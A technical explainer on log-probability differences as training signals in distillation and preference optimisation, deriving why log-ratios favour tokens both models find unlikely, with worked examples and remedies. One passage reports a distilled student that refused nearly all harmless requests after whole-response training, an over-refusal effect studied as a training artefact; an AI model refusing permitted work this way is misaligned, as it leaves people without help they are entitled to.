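# Log-probability differences as a training signal for language models, and their bias toward tokens that were already unlikely

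## What a log-probability difference is and how training uses it

A log-probability difference measures how much more likely a piece of text is under one language model than under another, or under one prompt than under another for the same model. Developers use it in fine-tuning, where they take a model that has already learned to predict text from a large corpus and train it to follow instructions, reason better or imitate a stronger model. They compute the difference for each token (a word or a piece of a word) and use it to decide whether to make that token more or less likely, and by how much.

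In on-policy distillation, a common training method, a student model writes text and a teacher model scores every token with a log-probability difference. *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, GLM-5, the MiMo series and DeepSeek-V4 among the flagship models whose developers have used it.

A log-probability difference depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a token that goes from 0.01% to 0.1% scores as high as one that goes from 8% to 80%. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect.

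### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

At each step a language model takes the text so far, the context, and assigns a number called a logit to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

All tokens share the softmax denominator, so raising one token's logit lowers the probability of every other token. The log-probability of token $i$ is the natural logarithm of its probability, $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is its logit. A token with probability 1 has log-probability 0. Lower probabilities give negative values, about −0.22 for 0.8 and about −6.9 for 0.001, with no lower limit.

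Logarithms are convenient because responses are long. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. Five hundred tokens at 0.5 each give a product near $3 \times 10^{-151}$. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, here about −347:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a model viewed as a policy, a rule for choosing the next token. The difference between two models' log-probabilities for a response is the sum of the differences at each token, so one token with an extreme difference can dominate the total.

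### The log-ratio and the probability gap

Suppose two models give the same token, in the same context, the probabilities $p$ and $q$. The log-ratio is $\log q - \log p$, which equals $\log(q/p)$. The probability gap is the plain difference $q - p$. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-OPD*, contrast the two measures on a pair of cases:

| Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Log-ratio | Probability gap |
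|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 | log 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | log 10 ≈ 2.30 | 0.0009 |

The gap is 800 times larger in the top row, where the teacher gives the token a probability of 80%. In the bottom row, the teacher gives the token a probability of only 0.1%, and the student gives it an even lower one. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of token a low-low token, and in their measurements they count a token as low-low if its probability is at most 1% under both models.

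The log-ratio is also unbounded. If the student's probability stays at 0.5 while the teacher's falls from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-10}$, the log-ratio goes from −3.9 to −13.1 to −22.3, but the probability gap only moves from −0.49 to −0.50. The two measures always have the same sign, so they push the token's probability in the same direction and differ only in how strongly. *PowerOPD* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) puts both into one family, $(q^\alpha - p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which equals the probability gap at $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the log-ratio as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

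Averaging changes the picture. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, weighted by the first of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

When $P$ is the student and $Q$ is the teacher, as is usual in on-policy distillation, the divergence is called the reverse KL. Because it weights each log-ratio by the student's probability, the token at 0.08 contributes about 0.18 in absolute size and the token at 0.0001 contributes about 0.0002, although their log-ratios have the same size.

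Computing this average requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary (a full-vocabulary signal), which takes a lot of memory and data transfer. Most implementations therefore score only the token that the student wrote. This sampled-token signal is correct on average but noisy. Zhao and colleagues point out that an extreme log-ratio has a small weight in the full sum but counts in full in the sampled version whenever the student writes that token.

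### Four comparisons

**Trained model against reference model.** Preference optimisation starts from pairs of responses, one of which a judge preferred. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a fixed reference model, usually the same model before training:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The justification comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. A common version maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that, for the policy that maximises this objective, the reward equals the expression above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the log-ratio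 can stand in for the reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO; Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains the model to give the preferred response the higher log-ratio.

**Teacher against student.** On-policy distillation scores each token $y_t$ that the student wrote:

$$\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is positive where the teacher $\pi_T$ gives the token more probability than the student does.

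**One model with and without privileged context.** Self-distillation needs no separate teacher. The same model scores the student's text a second time with extra material $c$ in its prompt, such as a correct solution or the error messages from a failed program:

$$\log \pi_{\bar\theta}(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The bar marks parameters held fixed during the update. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov et al., 2026) also contrasts two privileged contexts, a correct solution and an incorrect one. With equal weights, the student's term cancels and half the log-ratio between the two teachers remains.

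**A model after and before reinforcement learning.** Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, run reinforcement learning on a small model, where it is cheap, and then measure what the run changed:

$$\Delta_T(y \mid x) = \log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{T_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y \mid x)$$

They call this difference the policy shift. It is positive on responses that reinforcement learning made more likely, and they use it to train a different, often stronger, model. They rely on the DPO identity to recover a reward from a trained policy. If the policy's log-ratio to its reference equals the reward up to scale and a constant, then the log-ratio between the two checkpoints can be used as the reward. This assumes that the small model came close to the best policy for its objective.

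The formulas look alike, but they differ in which terms change during training. In preference optimisation, the first term changes and the reference stays fixed. In distillation, the subtracted term changes because it belongs to the student, while in the policy shift neither term changes.

### From score to update

Distillation methods mostly apply their scores through the policy gradient, the standard update of reinforcement learning:

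$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the token's log-probability fastest. Training multiplies this gradient by the advantage $A_t$, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and doubling the advantage doubles the step.

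In ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the advantage comes from the outcome. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. On-policy distillation instead uses the log-ratio as the advantage, so each token gets its own value.

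Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure in code. The student writes a response, and the sampling software records the log-probability of each token. The teacher then processes the finished text once and returns its log-probabilities for the same tokens. The program subtracts the student's value from the teacher's and passes the result to the reinforcement-learning routine as the advantage. In software that already penalises divergence from a reference model, this can be a one-line change that replaces the reference model with the teacher. Each token's update uses that token's advantage and ignores those of later tokens. Thinking Machines Lab kept this simplification because including later tokens did not improve results.

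The routine treats the log-ratio as a constant when it computes the gradient, although the log-ratio depends on the student's own probability. For the reverse KL, this shortcut leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the omitted term, the mean of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the student's own distribution, is zero. *OPD+* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same shortcut biases the gradient for divergences in general.

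Some methods use the log-ratio in a more limited way. Pan and colleagues keep the GRPO advantage and use the log-ratio only to adjust its size at each token. A clamp prevents the advantage from changing sign, so an extreme log-ratio can enlarge or shrink an update but cannot turn reinforcement into suppression.

### Matching a target and maximising a reward

In teacher–student distillation, the score depends on the current student's probabilities, so it changes during training. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) explains that the score's average over the student's own tokens is the negative reverse KL, which reaches its maximum of zero when student and teacher agree. For the token in the bottom row of the table, the score falls from log 10 towards zero as training raises the student's probability from 0.0001 towards the teacher's 0.001. At zero, the score stops pushing the probability up, and if the student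 overshoots, the score becomes negative. A low-low token, which is unlikely under both models, can therefore receive a large score for a while, but its target probability is still only 0.001.

Training can depart from this ideal course. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) reports that in long reasoning texts, some tokens keep a large student–teacher difference even after the overall loss has flattened.

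The policy shift works differently because it doesn't depend on the student's probabilities. If reinforcement learning raised a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 in the small model, the new student receives a reward of log 10 for writing that token in that context, whether its own probability for the token is 0.0001 or 0.9. With no other term in the objective, the best policy in a given context puts all its probability on the token with the largest log-ratio, even if both small models gave that token a very low probability.

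Feng and colleagues therefore add a penalty, $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from the student's starting point $\pi_S$. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_{\mathrm{ref}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The starting probability matters again. In a one-token response, a token that has a starting probability of 0.0001 under the student and a log-ratio of log 10 rises, before rescaling, to 0.001 with $\alpha = 1$ and to 0.01 with $\alpha = 0.5$. The reward is still nonzero at this optimum, but the penalty balances it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reaches the same form for a contrast between any "positive" and "negative" model, and notes that the reward does not depend on the absolute competence of either model.

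Matching and maximising turn out to be points on one scale. Yang and colleagues add and subtract the log-probability of a reference model inside the distillation objective and obtain

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\log \frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Matching a teacher is thus the same as maximising a fixed log-ratio under a KL penalty of equal weight. Yang and colleagues then multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$. The best policy, with the normalising constant that *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) writes out, satisfies

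$$\log \pi^* = \lambda \log \pi_T + (1 - \lambda) \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log Z$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the target is the teacher. Above 1 the target lies past the teacher on the line from reference to teacher, and as $\lambda$ grows, training comes closer to maximising the log-ratio alone. So how much a log-ratio can raise the probability of an unlikely token depends heavily on the strength of the anchor, which does not appear in the formula for the score.

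### Three claims about unlikely tokens

The complaint that log-ratio signals favour unlikely tokens contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does not establish the others.

**There is some evidence that unlikely tokens get larger scores.** The formula gives the same score to any two tokens whose probabilities differ by the same factor, so rare tokens score higher only if their probabilities differ by larger factors in practice. In the DIAL-OPD experiments, Zhao and colleagues kept the 10% of tokens with the largest absolute scores. Low-low tokens made up 20.59% of this selection and 49.80% of its total score. This result describes only tokens chosen for their large scores, in one teacher–student pair. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba found a similar pattern in models before and after reinforcement learning. The tokens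 with the highest log-ratios had clearly lower probabilities in both models.

**Unlikely tokens get larger updates.** An update is a score times a gradient, and the gradient's size also depends on the token's probability. The Qwen team shows that for a token with probability $p$ and multiplier $A$, the absolute values of the gradient across all the logits sum to $2|A|(1-p)$. With a score of log 10, the sum is 4.6 for a token at 0.0001 and 4.2 for one at 0.08, so the rarer token gets a slightly larger update. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues instead that the basic policy gradient updates low-probability tokens much more weakly. Both can be right, because the Qwen formula describes a token that the model has already written, whereas the opposing argument multiplies by the token's probability to account for how often the model writes it. With that weighting, the token at 0.08 gets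 an update over 700 times as large as the one at 0.0001.

The claim that **the model ends up preferring unlikely tokens** is the one with practical consequences, and it needs the most evidence. A token can receive large updates and still end up with a probability of one in a thousand, so the model rarely produces it. Feng and colleagues warn that a weak KL penalty can lead to a worse problem, in which the student drifts into contexts where both small models assign low probability and the log-ratio becomes a noisy target. Suppressing a token also raises the total probability of the others, because softmax probabilities sum to one, and the tokens that gain may be ones whose scores did not stand out.

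## Derivations: when a proportional measure favours unlikely tokens and when it does not

Two tokens whose probabilities differ by the same factor get the same log-ratio, but they don't have the same room to differ. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.0001, the teacher can give it a thousand times as much. If the student gives it 0.6, the teacher cannot even double it. Four possible next tokens are enough to work out what follows:

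| Token | Student, $p$ | Teacher, $q$ | Log-ratio | Probability gap | Highest possible log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.10 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.0999 | 0.149 | 0.40 | 0.0491 | 2.30 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2.30 | 0.0009 | 9.21 |

D is the low-low token. It has the largest score by a wide margin and the smallest gap.

### A ceiling on gains and no floor under losses

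The teacher's probability $q$ is at most 1, so the score $\log q - \log p$ cannot exceed $-\log p$. This ceiling is 0.69 for a token with a student probability of 0.5 and 9.21 for one with a student probability of 0.0001. C would score about 2.30 if the teacher assigned it a probability of 1, and D gets the same score when the teacher assigns it 0.001. A and B could not score that high with any teacher. The largest positive scores can therefore only go to tokens to which the student assigns low probability.

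Losses have no such limit, because the teacher's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. In *PowerOPD*, Zhao and colleagues scored a 1.7-billion-parameter student's answers to 512 mathematics problems before any training. The lowest scores were almost −50.

Gains and losses also differ in how often they can occur. The teacher gives each token that scores at least $c$ at least $e^c$ times the student's probability. The teacher's probabilities for these tokens sum to at most 1, so the student's sum to at most $e^{-c}$. The student therefore writes tokens with scores of 2.30 or more at most 10% of the time, and tokens with scores of 9.21 or more at most once in 10,000. Large losses have no such limit, because the student can constantly write a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy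 Divergence* (2026) describes the same contrast for whole responses and attributes unstable training to the frequent, unbounded penalties.

The average score under the student is never positive. The average of a logarithm cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so

$$\sum_v p_v \log \frac{q_v}{p_v} \le \log \sum_v p_v \frac{q_v}{p_v} = \log 1 = 0$$

The left side, −0.023 here, is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher. The student samples its text from its own probabilities, so no other model can predict that text better on average.

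### The average update

A large score does not yet mean a large update. The policy gradient multiplies the score $s_u$ of the token that the student wrote by the gradient of its log-probability. With respect to the logit of token $v$, that gradient is $1 - p_v$ if the student wrote $v$ and $-p_v$ if it wrote something else. Averaging over everything the student could write gives

$$\sum_u p_u s_u \left(\mathbf{1}[u=v] - p_v\right) = p_v s_v - p_v \sum_u p_u s_u = p_v \left(s_v + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

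Because of the factor $p_v$, D's logit gets an average push of only about 0.0002, compared with 0.053 for B, 0.042 for C and −0.096 for A. D's push is less than 1/200 of B's, even though its score is 15 times B's.

Several papers derive this formula in different ways. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) obtains it as one case of a formula for a broad class of divergences. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a policy gradient whose advantage, the score plus the KL divergence, averages to zero over the student's distribution. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same expression and shows that the push vanishes as the student's probability goes to zero, because $p \log p$ does. It adds that this affects only how fast the student learns within a limited budget, since the best solution is still to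 match the teacher.

D's probability can still rise at first, through the softmax denominator. A step of size one along the average update would raise it by almost 4%, almost entirely because A's term in the denominator shrinks. Once A, B and C are close to the teacher's values, the only remaining effect on D is the tiny update to its own logit.

### Which tokens each objective learns first

In this calculation the averaged log-ratio underweights unlikely tokens, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. To find out how much this slows learning, Strauss and colleagues compared the reverse KL with the forward KL, which averages $\log(q/p)$ under the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. The forward KL pushes each logit by $q - p$, with no factor of $p$ in front. D gets a push of 0.0009, four times its push under the reverse KL. For a token at 0.0001 under the student and 0.5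 under the teacher, the forward KL's push would be several hundred times larger.

Training on the reverse KL can stall even when the models disagree almost completely. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the student gives the first a probability of 0.9999 while the teacher gives it 0.01. That token's score is −4.6, but the average score is also about −4.6 because the student almost always picks that token. The gradient on each logit depends on the difference between the two scores, so its magnitude is only about 0.0014. With the forward KL, it is about 0.99.

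Strauss and colleagues prove a gap in learning time for a token that starts at a very small probability $p_0$. Under the forward KL, the student comes close to the teacher's probability in a number of steps that grows no faster than $\log(1/p_0)$. Under the reverse KL, the number of steps grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{p_0^{-1/(1+\ln(|V|-1))}}{\ln(1/p_0)}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. An equal mixture of the two losses shares the forward KL's fast bound. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with their average and also lies between the two KL divergences, shares the slow one.

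The proof assumes a tabular student, whose logits are the trainable parameters, so learning in one context doesn't affect any other. It also assumes that the student keeps reaching the context being studied with at least some fixed probability. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The exponent on $1/p_0$ is about 0.48 with four tokens but only about 0.08 with a vocabulary of 150,000, so for large vocabularies the lower bound grows very slowly as $p_0$ shrinks. The bound also leaves out constants that depend on the vocabulary. Real training could be slower than the bound, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that.

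The code-completion experiment by Strauss and colleagues is better evidence about real models. They collected 96 functions in 14 Python libraries, all published after the release of the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and wrote 480 short programs that stop just before the function's name. The teacher was a larger Qwen model with extra training on these functions. They looked at the prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the correct name a probability of at most one in a thousand. With the forward KL or the equal mixture, the student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did. With the reverse KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, it improved much more slowly. All four losses used the full vocabulary, so the difference cannot be due to a failure to sample the rare names.

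The result was reversed on school mathematics. The students, Qwen3 base models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, already solved 13.0% and 23.3% of the test problems before distillation. The reverse KL matched or beat the forward KL with every teacher, and its advantage grew as teacher size increased from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The tokens that gained most under the reverse KL were usually ones to which the student already gave a high probability, while those that gained most under the forward KL often started out unlikely. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the forward KL pushes a small student to imitate reasoning that it can't carry through. Whether neglecting unlikely tokens does harm therefore depends on whether the student needs them.

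### How an unlikely token regains weight

The averaged formula limits the effect of D's large score only while it includes the factor $p$. Several common training choices remove or outweigh that factor.

Most distillation runs score only the token that the student generated. D comes up once in 10,000 draws, and when it does, its logit gets a push of 2.30. B's logit gets a push of 0.11 when B comes up. Drawing D also changes the probabilities of the other tokens. A step of size one after that draw would raise D only to 0.26%, but it would cut A from 60% to 40% and double C to 21%. Real steps are far smaller and combine many tokens, so over time the combined pushes approach their average, and any remaining deviation is noise.

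The ceiling limits how much of this noise can come from positive scores. Scores above $c$ occur with probability at most $e^{-c}$, so the mean squared positive score cannot exceed 2 for any vocabulary, while the mean squared negative score has no upper limit. The most disruptive draws are therefore likely to be tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability, and many of those are not low-low tokens.

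Selecting tokens by the size of their score gives D more weight. In 10,000 draws from the example, D supplies 0.12% of the total absolute score. If a developer keeps only the 10% of draws with the largest scores, the selection consists of D and 999 copies of C, and D's share rises to 0.57%. In the DIAL-OPD experiments, low-low tokens supplied about half of the total score in such a selection. When Zhao and colleagues kept 20% of tokens instead of 10%, the low-low share of the selected tokens fell from 20.59% to 10.26%. Both figures amount to about 2% of all the tokens the student generated, so nearly all the low-low tokens in the wider selection seem to be in the narrower one too. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate runs. The measurements use absolute scores, so many of these tokens may be ones to which the student gives a low probability and the teacher a far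 lower one.

Weighting candidates equally has a more drastic effect. Suppose a method scores all four tokens and gives each a weight of one quarter instead of its probability:

| Rule for the update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, weighted by the student's probabilities | −0.096 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.0002 |
| Forward KL | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.0009 |
| Log-ratio, equal weights | −0.447 | −0.162 | 0.033 | 0.576 |
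| Log-ratio, a single draw of D | −1.382 | −0.691 | −0.230 | 2.302 |

With equal weights, D gets almost all of the upward push. B's logit goes down even though the teacher gives B more probability than the student does, because a token's logit rises only if its score is above the average, and D's large score raises that average above B's score. Feng and colleagues' method for transferring a policy shift avoids this by weighting each candidate by the student's probability. Preference optimisation has no such weights. Its response pairs come from a fixed dataset, and each pair counts once, however unlikely its responses are under the current model.

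Summing log-ratios over the rest of the response can also favour an unlikely token. Strauss and colleagues show that a loss over complete responses acts like a token-by-token loss with a different teacher, whose probability for token $v$ is proportional to

$$q_v \, e^{-K_v}$$

$K_v$ is the KL divergence between student and teacher over everything that follows $v$. Suppose the two models agree perfectly after D, but their divergence totals 5 after A, B or C. D's target then rises from 0.1% to about 13%. At the example's rate of 0.023 per token, a divergence of 5 builds up in about 220 tokens.

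A navigation task on a binary tree shows how badly the whole-response loss can do. The teacher strongly prefers the correct first turn but is indifferent after the wrong one. The untrained student is indifferent everywhere, so it already agrees with the teacher after a wrong first turn. One update with the whole-response loss makes the student put nearly all its probability on the wrong turn, and recovery takes a number of steps exponential in the square of the tree's depth. With token-by-token losses, the number of steps grows no faster than the depth times its logarithm.

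They found a similar effect in language models when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 prompts, half harmful requests and half harmless. Its teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests, but the student trained on whole responses refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the two models' predictions differ little once a refusal begins. The effect fades as the student learns the later tokens, and it can help when the easier response is also correct. Ignoring later tokens, a common practice, avoids the effect.

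### Amplifying the ratio

The choices so far mostly change the route by which the student approaches the teacher. Amplification changes the destination. Let $p$ be the student's starting distribution, hold the scores $s_v = \log(q_v/p_v)$ fixed, and choose a new distribution $\pi$ to maximise $k$ times the average score minus the KL divergence from $p$. Writing $\pi^*_v = p_v e^{k s_v}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, the objective becomes

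$$k \sum_v \pi_v s_v - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The divergence on the right is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best distribution is therefore

$$\pi^*_v = \frac{p_v}{Z}\left(\frac{q_v}{p_v}\right)^k$$

At $k = 1$ the student's probability cancels and the result is exactly the teacher. Above 1, the powers of the ratio begin to outweigh the starting probabilities:

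| $k$ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (student) | 60% | 30% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| 1 (teacher) | 50% | 35% | 14.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.25 | 47.4% | 36.1% | 16.3% | 0.18% |
| 2 | 39.4% | 38.6% | 21.0% | 0.95% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 38.0% | 26.4% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 42.7% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 5.6% | 6.3% | 86.0% |

As $k$ grows without limit, the token with the largest ratio takes all the probability. D overtakes B when $k$ exceeds the difference between their starting log-probabilities divided by the difference between their scores:

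$$k > \frac{\log p_B - \log p_D}{s_D - s_B} = \frac{8.01}{2.15} \approx 3.7$$

A rarer token needs a larger $k$ or a larger ratio to become the most likely output. But the token with the highest ratio will become the most likely at some $k$, however low its probability is under both models.

Developers usually use the milder values in this table. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the scaling factor, report gains in mathematics and code from moderate values above 1. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses 1.25 in a comparison run, with the starting student as the reference, which adds a quarter of a fixed log-ratio to the ordinary score. When the student's probability for D reaches the teacher's 0.001, the ordinary score is zero, but the added term still contributes 0.58.

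In policy-shift training the effective $k$ is harder to know. Feng and colleagues vary their KL penalty between 0.5 and 2.5, which corresponds to a $k$ between 0.4 and 2. But their log-ratio already has an unknown scale, because it depends on how strongly the small model's training penalised divergence. The two checkpoints aren't enough to determine that scale. The ratio also comes from different models than the starting probabilities do, so no value of $k$ is guaranteed to recover a teacher.

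### Replacing the logarithm

A direct remedy is to replace the logarithm with a function that is less steep near zero. The power family $(q^a - p^a)/a$ contains the logarithm as a limit, because $x^a = e^{a \log x} \approx 1 + a \log x$ when $a$ is small. Subtracting the two expansions and dividing by $a$ leaves $\log q - \log p$. The scores in the example change as follows:

| Token | Log-ratio ($a \to 0$) | $a = 0.1$ | $a = 0.5$ | Probability gap ($a = 1$) |
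|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.049 |
| D | 2.30 | 1.03 | 0.04 | 0.0009 |

If both probabilities shrink by a factor $\varepsilon$, the score shrinks by $\varepsilon^a$. Only the logarithmic score, where $a$ is zero, stays the same. For any positive $a$, the score also stays within $\pm 1/a$, so it can't become arbitrarily negative. Zhao and colleagues chose this family for PowerOPD because it is bounded and always has the right sign. They argue that the log-ratio's extreme values come from the probabilities that models estimate least reliably. At large $a$, only high probabilities contribute much. With $a = 10$, even a probability of 0.6 contributes only about 0.006 before the division by $a$.

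DIAL-OPD links the two measures by another route, the logarithmic mean of the two probabilities:

$$L(p,q) = \int_0^1 p^{1-u} q^u \, du = \frac{q-p}{\log q - \log p}$$

The probability gap is the log-ratio multiplied by this mean, $L$, which always lies between $p$ and $q$. $L$ is 0.32 for B and 0.0004 for D. Zhao and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute log-ratio times $L^\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ gives the absolute log-ratio and $\beta = 1$ gives the absolute gap. In the example, D drops from first place to last as $\beta$ rises from 0.30 to 0.41.

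The two families treat one-sided disagreements differently. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the other's probability approaches zero. With the power family, the score approaches a finite limit for every positive $a$. With the DIAL-OPD ranking, it still grows without limit if $\beta$ is below 1, approaches 0.5 if $\beta$ is 1, and falls to zero if $\beta$ is above 1. A high $\beta$ would discard some of the strongest disagreements along with the tokens to which both models give low probability.

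Other methods limit only the negative scores. *SAVOR* (2026) describes TOP-D, which replaces the teacher with a mixture of teacher and student, so that the score can't fall below $\log(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the teacher's share. With equal shares the floor is −0.69, but D still scores 1.70. *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives a floor from a similar mixture but uses the original log-ratio, which it prevents from falling below that value, so ordinary tokens and D keep their original scores.

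*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) ignores the size of the score and gives +1 where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and −1 where it is lower. D then gets the same score as B, but after averaging over the student's distribution, D's push is 0.00012 and B's is 0.36, because the student samples B 3,000 times as often.

None of these replacements changes the equilibrium of teacher–student training, as long as the score has the right sign and the student gives every token some probability. The average push on a logit is $p_v$ times the token's score minus the mean score. If the two distributions differ, some tokens have positive scores and others negative ones, so the push can be zero on every logit only when student and teacher agree. With unlimited training, a student with freely adjustable logits should therefore reach the same distribution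 under the log-ratio, the probability gap or the bare sign. In practice, results differ because of limited training, limited capacity and noise. A fixed policy shift has no such equilibrium.

### The case for a proportional measure

Won, Lee and colleagues give the strongest theoretical defence of the log-ratio in *Differential Information* (2025). They ask what a preference dataset must contain for training to turn a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into a particular target $\pi^*$. Their answer starts from the ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, rescaled to sum to one. They call this the differential information distribution because it describes what changes between the two models.

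Suppose the preferred responses come from the reference model and the rejected ones from a third model with

$$\pi_l(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

This is the amplification formula applied in reverse, moving away from the target. The preferences then encode $(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\beta$, and preference training fits the exponential of the reward to this quantity. Training therefore ends at $\pi^*$ if the reward is $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, and Won and colleagues prove that no other form works.

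The four tokens show why a proportional measure is appropriate here. With the student as the reference and the teacher as the target, the differential information distribution puts 74% of its weight on D, because D's ratio is 10 and the others are close to 1. A model trained to match this distribution directly would write D about three times out of four. A reward based on the log-ratio divides out the reference, so training on the same data gives D its correct probability of 0.1%. D's large score therefore matches the tenfold increase its probability needs.

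Won and colleagues checked this with small artificial distributions. They drew the reference logits at random, set the target by making the reference sharper or flatter, and sampled the rejected examples as the theorem requires. Training on the log-probability alone converged to the ratio distribution. Training with the log-ratio came closer to the target than four other preference methods did. They also report that real instruction-following datasets fit the differential-information interpretation better than the interpretation that preferences reflect the target model itself.

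The condition on the data is hard to meet, though. Sampling the rejected responses exactly requires knowing the target model in advance, and the proof assumes enough data to cover every possible response. In the example with $\beta = 1$, D would be the preferred answer in about 10 of every 100,000 pairs and the rejected one in about 1. An estimate of this tenfold ratio from a dataset of ordinary size would be very poor. The theorem also concerns preference pairs, so it doesn't justify the log-ratio as a way to choose or weight tokens in distillation.

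A more practical argument for logarithms comes from *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026), which checks model outputs by comparing the model's probability for each token with a reference probability based on how common the token is in general text. The reference probabilities are often so small that subtracting them barely changes the model's probability, but both contribute to a difference of logarithms. The method only scores finished text, so a noisy value can at worst cause a wrong flag, whereas in distillation it would change the model.

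Statisticians have argued about the same property in scoring rules, which grade a forecaster's probabilities after the outcome is known. A logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the outcome is the token the student wrote and the forecasters are the two models, the log-ratio is the difference between their logarithmic scores. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves that the logarithmic rule is the only one that rewards honest forecasts and depends only on the probability of the actual outcome. *QSL Comparison* adds that it is also the only rule that agrees with Bayesian updating of trust in competing forecasters.

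The main alternative to the logarithmic rule is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of $2q_i - \sum_j q_j^2$ when outcome $i$ occurs. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, showed that it is the only rule with four desirable properties, up to a change of scale. A forecaster who reports $q$ when the true probabilities are $p$ loses $\sum_v (p_v - q_v)^2$ on average. This loss is at most 2, whereas the logarithmic rule's average loss is the KL divergence, which has no upper limit. In the example, D accounts for less than a hundredth of a percent of the quadratic loss.

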